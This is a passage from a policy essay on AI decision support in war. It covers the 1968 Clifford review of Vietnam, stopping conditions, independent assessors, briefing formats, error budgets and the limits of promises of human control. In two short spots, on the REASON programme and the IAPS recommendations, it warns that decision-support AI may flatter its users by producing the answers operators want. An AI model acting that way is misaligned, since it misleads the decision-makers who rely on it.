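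There are too few cases yet to tell whether AI lengthens or shortens wars. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Transforming Conflict and Peace* names only three wars, those in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, as testing grounds for AI. The wars in Ukraine and Iran were still going on in December 2026, so nobody knows their full length. The wars between states that Powell counted lasted fifteen months on average, but their lengths varied enormously. If the typical variation is about as large as the average, the average length of any three wars will typically differ from the overall average by about nine months through chance alone. Even if AI lengthened wars by half, three cases might not show it clearly.

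Long wars give armies more time to adopt AI. Ukraine's armed forces use far more of it now than they did in 2022. A researcher who compared wars by how much AI the armies used might therefore find that the heaviest users fought the longest, even if AI had no effect on how long the wars lasted.

The wars that AI prevents would distort the comparison too. Suppose that without AI there would be ten wars, six lasting six months and four lasting three years, for an average of 18 months. With AI, one side's advantage is so obvious that the weaker opponents in the six short wars concede without fighting. The other four wars last exactly as long as before, but the average doubles to 36 months. Anyone who looked only at the wars that happened would conclude that AI had lengthened wars.

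Researchers could test the steps in each argument without waiting for dozens of wars to end. To see whether robotic supply vehicles reduce casualties, they could compare units that received the vehicles early with similar units that received them later. They could then ask voters whether lower casualties made them more willing to continue the war. To test the argument that AI shortens wars, they could ask officers on each side of a wargame to estimate their chances of winning after every round, with and without AI, and measure how quickly the estimates converged.

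## Ways to keep the measure from replacing the aim

Such tests would take years, and governments at war have to judge their progress now. Most of the safeguards available to them depend more on who reports to whom, and what they have to report, than on software. The US government tried several of these safeguards in early 1968, when it changed its view of the Vietnam War while still fighting it.

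### Clark Clifford's questions

After the Tet Offensive, the American military asked for 206,000 more troops. President Johnson told Clark Clifford, who had just replaced McNamara as secretary of defense, to work out how to find them and what sending them would do to the country. Clifford still believed in the war when he spent three days questioning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as he later told the broadcaster WGBH. They didn't know how long the war would take, how many more troops it would need, or whether 206,000 would be enough. Their only plan was to wear the enemy down until it gave up, and they had no sign that it was close to doing so. By the end of his review, Clifford had turned against the war.

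On 14 March Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, proposed a wider study that would start with a careful, factual account of the past year, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1968). On 25 March Acheson and other senior statesmen, known as the Wise Men, met for briefings at the State Department. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* reproduces Clifford's recollection that General DePuy, now working for the Joint Chiefs, gave an encouraging account. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, responded by asking, "Who the hell is there left for us to be fighting?" He had calculated that with 80,000 dead and three wounded for each of them, the enemy had lost 320,000 men, but DePuy thought it had at most 240,000 regular soldiers.

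His calculation was unfair because many wounded men return to duty. By MACV's own allowance of 35 permanent losses for every 100 dead, the enemy would have lost about 108,000 men, and it was sending replacements. But the exchange showed that the count was little help in predicting when the fighting would end. The two other briefers, from the CIA and the State Department, were gloomier, and by eleven that night most of the group favoured de-escalation.

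Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had drafted questions for Johnson to ask the group the next day. He kept them as close as he could to the ones he had prepared for a similar meeting the previous November, so that Johnson could see how opinions had changed. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, written for that earlier meeting, Rostow had also suggested that an aide tally each man's answers. Asking the same questions each time makes it harder to redefine success without noticing. The group had hoped for slow but steady progress in November, but in March most of its members thought the United States could no longer achieve its aim in the time it had left.

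Johnson was taken aback. "Maybe I haven't gotten the whole story," he said, and he asked to hear from the briefers himself. But he was partly responsible for what he heard. That morning he had told two generals to give the group a "factual, cold honest picture" and also to stress the good morale of the South Vietnamese army.

It took more than information to change the policy. General Maxwell Taylor heard the same briefings and was no more discouraged afterward. McNamara had told Johnson more than two years earlier that victory was uncertain. This time the troop request forced a decision, and Clifford, the new secretary of defense, was handling it. Johnson said that meeting the request and calling up reserves would cost $15 billion, when he already feared a deficit of more than $30 billion and a run on the dollar. Democratic officials feared losing the November election. Clifford also recruited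 allies across the government to help change Johnson's mind, and they quietly asked whether other colleagues were on their side.

According to the official history in the LBJ Library (2025), Johnson announced a de-escalation on 31 March. He also said he would not run for re-election. The limits on bombing had little effect at first, because bad weather around Hanoi would have restricted it anyway. American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. The review is good evidence that asking how a war will end can expose the lack of a plan, but it also suggests that officials need a lot of outside pressure to act on the answer.

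### Conditions for stopping

A government could answer Clifford's questions in writing before it starts fighting. In the rocket war, the cabinet might record that its aim is a border that stays quiet after the troops go home. It might also require a new vote on whether to continue if more than five rockets a week are still landing on day 90, or if the army loses more than 125 soldiers in any month. Ministers would have to put their reasons on record, but they could choose to keep fighting. Changing the aim would also require a vote and recorded reasons, so the aim could not drift as American aims in Afghanistan did.

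The limit on monthly deaths would also help when a war gets worse at a steady pace, which Gartner's theory suggests an army will tolerate. If deaths rose by ten a month from 100, the limit would bring the war back to the cabinet in the fourth month.

There is little direct evidence that such conditions work. In March 1968 General Matthew Ridgway suggested giving South Vietnam two years to build an army that could defend it, after which the Americans would start to leave, but nobody tried this. In May, before talks with North Vietnam, Taylor sent Johnson a written statement of the American objective as a standard for measuring progress, according to the Office of the Historian, but by then American forces had been fighting for three years.

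The advance into North Korea in 1950 shows how a written condition can fail. MacArthur's orders let him cross the border only if China had not threatened to intervene. China did threaten to, but the advance continued. Someone other than the commander has to decide whether a condition still holds. The enemy can also exploit a condition it knows about. If the condition is fewer than five rockets a week for 90 days, the enemy can fire four a week and store the rest until the 90 days are over.

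A more serious objection is that stopping conditions limit leaders' choices and encourage the enemy to wait. Suppose the two sides in the bargaining model could agree on any share for A from 0.40 to 0.60. If both learn that A will probably leave on day 90, they might cut their estimates of A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. The range would then fall to between 0.20 and 0.40, so they could still make peace, but A would get much less. The Taliban had little reason to settle when most of the coalition's troops were about to go home. Another danger, based on Friedman's work, is that a government might stop just before the enemy breaks.

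These are good arguments against announcing a withdrawal date, but they are much weaker against setting a private date for a review, because an enemy who waits for it can't be sure that the government will stop. If the government expects the enemy to break soon, it can vote to continue and say why. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took a similar approach to the bombing cut in 1968. He wanted no public conditions attached, but his private notes listed attacks that would lead the United States to resume full bombing. A review date may leak, though, as the request for 206,000 troops had that month, and an enemy who learned the date might time an offensive for it.

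Voting to renew a war might also become a habit. Ministers who have voted three times to continue have reputations to protect at the fourth vote, and they will read assessments written by people who work for them.

### Assessors who don't choose the targets

The people who run a campaign have reasons to report that it is working. A separate assessment staff would have access to the original video and intercepts, use its own methods, and report directly to the head of government. In 1968 the two gloomier briefers came from agencies that were not running the ground war. This doesn't prove that their independence made them right, but without them the Wise Men would have heard only DePuy's more optimistic briefing.

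If the separate staff used the targeting staff's AI model on the same footage, the two staffs might agree only because they had made the same mistake. The separate staff would need at least some different sources, such as interviews with prisoners or reports on the enemy's economy.

A leader can also abolish an unwelcome check. Under President Biden, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to help reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later eliminated the jobs and closed the offices, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Leaders can still ignore an office that the law makes harder to close. SIGAR, for example, criticised the rebuilding of Afghanistan for years while the war continued.

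Separate assessors can still lose local knowledge when they combine everything into national totals. Connable proposes contextual assessment instead. Commanders from the battalion upward would write narrative reports explaining their numbers, and each headquarters would add its own assessment and attach the reports from below. Under this system, a district adviser in Vietnam could have given a hamlet a C and explained that it was quiet only because an American company was camped beside it. An official in Washington who saw the grade rise could then have found out why.

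Keeping the original reports would also preserve doubts that officers leave out when they shorten the reports. But 250 narratives a month are too many for a president to read. A language model could help by finding every report that mentions a particular problem, such as soldiers selling their rifles, and showing the original passages. If it only summarised the reports, it might leave out the same doubts that a hurried officer would. Narratives are also hard to compare from month to month, and their writers may still soften bad news to protect their careers. The argument for using narratives rests mostly on how badly centralised numbers worked in Vietnam and Afghanistan, since no one has run two similar campaigns with different methods of assessment.

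### A briefing with room for bad news

Even a good assessment may reach the leader as two minutes of explosions. One remedy is to give every briefing fixed places for the enemy's successes, for uncertainty and for dissent, and not to let staff leave them blank. For the rocket war it might look like this:

| Item | This week |
|---|---|
| Targets struck | 40 reported launchers destroyed; the likely true number is 25 to 40 |
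| First aim: stop the rocket fire | 20 landings, down from 60 last week. The enemy may be running out of rockets or saving them |
| Second aim: keep the border quiet after withdrawal | No direct evidence. Estimated chance of a quiet year is 10 to 40 percent, unchanged since last month |
| Enemy's main success | Blew up an ammunition depot on Tuesday |
| Dissent | One analyst thinks most of the remaining launchers are now in tunnels, where bombing will not reach them |
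| Condition for review | More than five landings a week on day 90. Today is day 74 |

A leader could still be pleased by the first row, but would see beside it that the chance of lasting quiet had not changed. The format also makes vague aims easier to spot. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Admiral Cooper said that American forces achieved their military objectives in Iran in less than forty days by degrading the country's ability to project power. Almost any large bombing campaign could meet an objective worded that way. A separate row for the Strait of Hormuz would have shown that it was closed.

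The wording of forecasts matters too. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to describe the risk of an uprising. Software could state that there is a 90 percent chance of one, or that unrest followed within some number of weeks in 90 percent of the cases where analysts saw the same warning signs. The second version invites a leader to ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled this one, since the figure might come from only ten cases, all in other countries.

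Staff could turn such a briefing into a ritual by reporting a minor enemy success each week and a dissent too mild to bother anyone. One defence is to let dissenters write their own entry and forbid anyone else to edit it. Software might also supply some of the dissent. An American intelligence research agency has a programme called REASON to develop tools that challenge analysts' conclusions, though an AI trained to please its users might object only to things they already doubt. No one has tested whether a briefing like this changes leaders' decisions. Johnson's surprise in 1968 suggests that it might, at least when the leader has been hearing a different account.

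### Rules for the software

CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, have proposed safeguards for AI decision support itself. CSET's proposals, written by Probasco and colleagues, focus on the people who use the systems. Commanders would decide when and where a system is suitable and withdraw it when conditions change. Operators would have to qualify, with examinations for those whose work involves lethal force, and whole units would need frequent recertification. Each unit would have an officer who keeps up with AI risks and records mistakes, an arrangement CSET compares to how armed forces already handle accidents.

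These rules would help with a detector that starts to fail because the enemy has changed its camouflage. They would help less with a forecast of when the enemy will give up, since a unit can't be certified against an outcome that happens once per war. The unit could at least record its shorter-term forecasts and check them against what happened. If a system gave ten different events an 80 percent chance and only four of them happened, commanders would have reason to distrust its longer-term forecasts too.

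Rosen and Anderson-Samways come closer to the problem of measures replacing aims in IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*. They warn that developers could accidentally reward a system for choosing low-value targets that are easy to confirm, and that a system might produce the answers its operators want. They recommend testing in realistic simulated conditions, buying only systems that produce readable records of their reasoning, and training commanders to recognise these failures. They also recommend that the military name a person accountable for each engagement and that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage.

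Thorough review would slow the military down, but perhaps less than one might expect. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes at each of three stages would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about three times the size of the 20-person cell that used Maven in exercises, but a small fraction of the 2,000 people that cell replaced. However, the reviewers would still be checking whether each target is a launcher, not whether destroying launchers is bringing peace closer.

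Checking the effects of strikes, as Larry Lewis urges, would address part of that gap. Suppose an air force carries out 12,000 strikes in a month and initially reports that 90 percent destroyed their targets. It could pick 400 at random and have a separate team examine them closely. If the team found that only 60 percent had succeeded, the true rate for all the strikes would very probably be within five percentage points of that. The leader would then receive an estimate of about 7,200 successes instead of 10,800.

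The team could also check whether destroying the targets mattered. If rocket fire declined as much in unbombed districts as in bombed ones, the bombing was probably not the main cause of the decline. Armies usually lack a record of what past strikes contributed to the war aim, and these checks would start to build one. They would work better for rocket fire than for an enemy government's willingness to negotiate, which can't be compared between bombed and unbombed districts.

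Some evidence suggests that studying effects can improve results. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but the two goals did not conflict. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* suggests using AI to assess civilian harm after strikes faster and on a large scale. It also found no Pentagon programme to develop AI for protecting civilians.

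A military may not want to know about its own errors. When the monitoring group Airwars identified a 20-year-old student killed in an AI-assisted American strike, it noted that no military had previously acknowledged harming civilians in such a strike. A rule that automatically suspends a program after too many errors would leave less room for reluctance. Brian Hudson borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering, where a company stops releasing new versions once its service has failed more than an agreed amount. A military could likewise suspend a damage-assessment program if checks showed that more than a tenth of the targets it listed as destroyed were intact. Commanders would be tempted to waive the rule whenever the fighting was going badly.

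### What human control covers

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that people will stay in control. In March 2026 Cooper said that AI tools had cut hours of work in the Iran war to seconds, but that humans always made the final decision on what to strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and partly autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans.

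Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed "that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Udinmwen noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

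Such commitments rightly guard against a machine starting an attack that no person chose. But a head of government who reads that 40 of 60 launchers have burned and orders another month of bombing would still comply with all of them, as would an officer who approves a strike using an old map. A preliminary American assessment of the attack on the school in Minab found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. The site was on an AI-generated target list, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, though AI's role in the strike is still unclear.

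Crootof argues that putting a human in the loop is not a solution, and gives the *Vincennes* as an example. She says the ship's combat system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the system was right and the crew ignored it. In both accounts, people made the final decision to fire and were wrong about the target.

Legal review can also miss the combined effect of thousands of strikes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* explains that the law requires a military to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike. Lawyers could approve all 13,000 strikes in a campaign without anyone asking whether the campaign was achieving its purpose.

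IAPS wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, with a named person accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. That would cover the officer with the old map. It would probably not cover a summary telling a president that the enemy is close to collapse, because the summary doesn't recommend a particular strike. Bessent spoke of launching major operations, but a war already under way can continue for months without a new one, so a leader can let it run without making any decision that the agreement covers.
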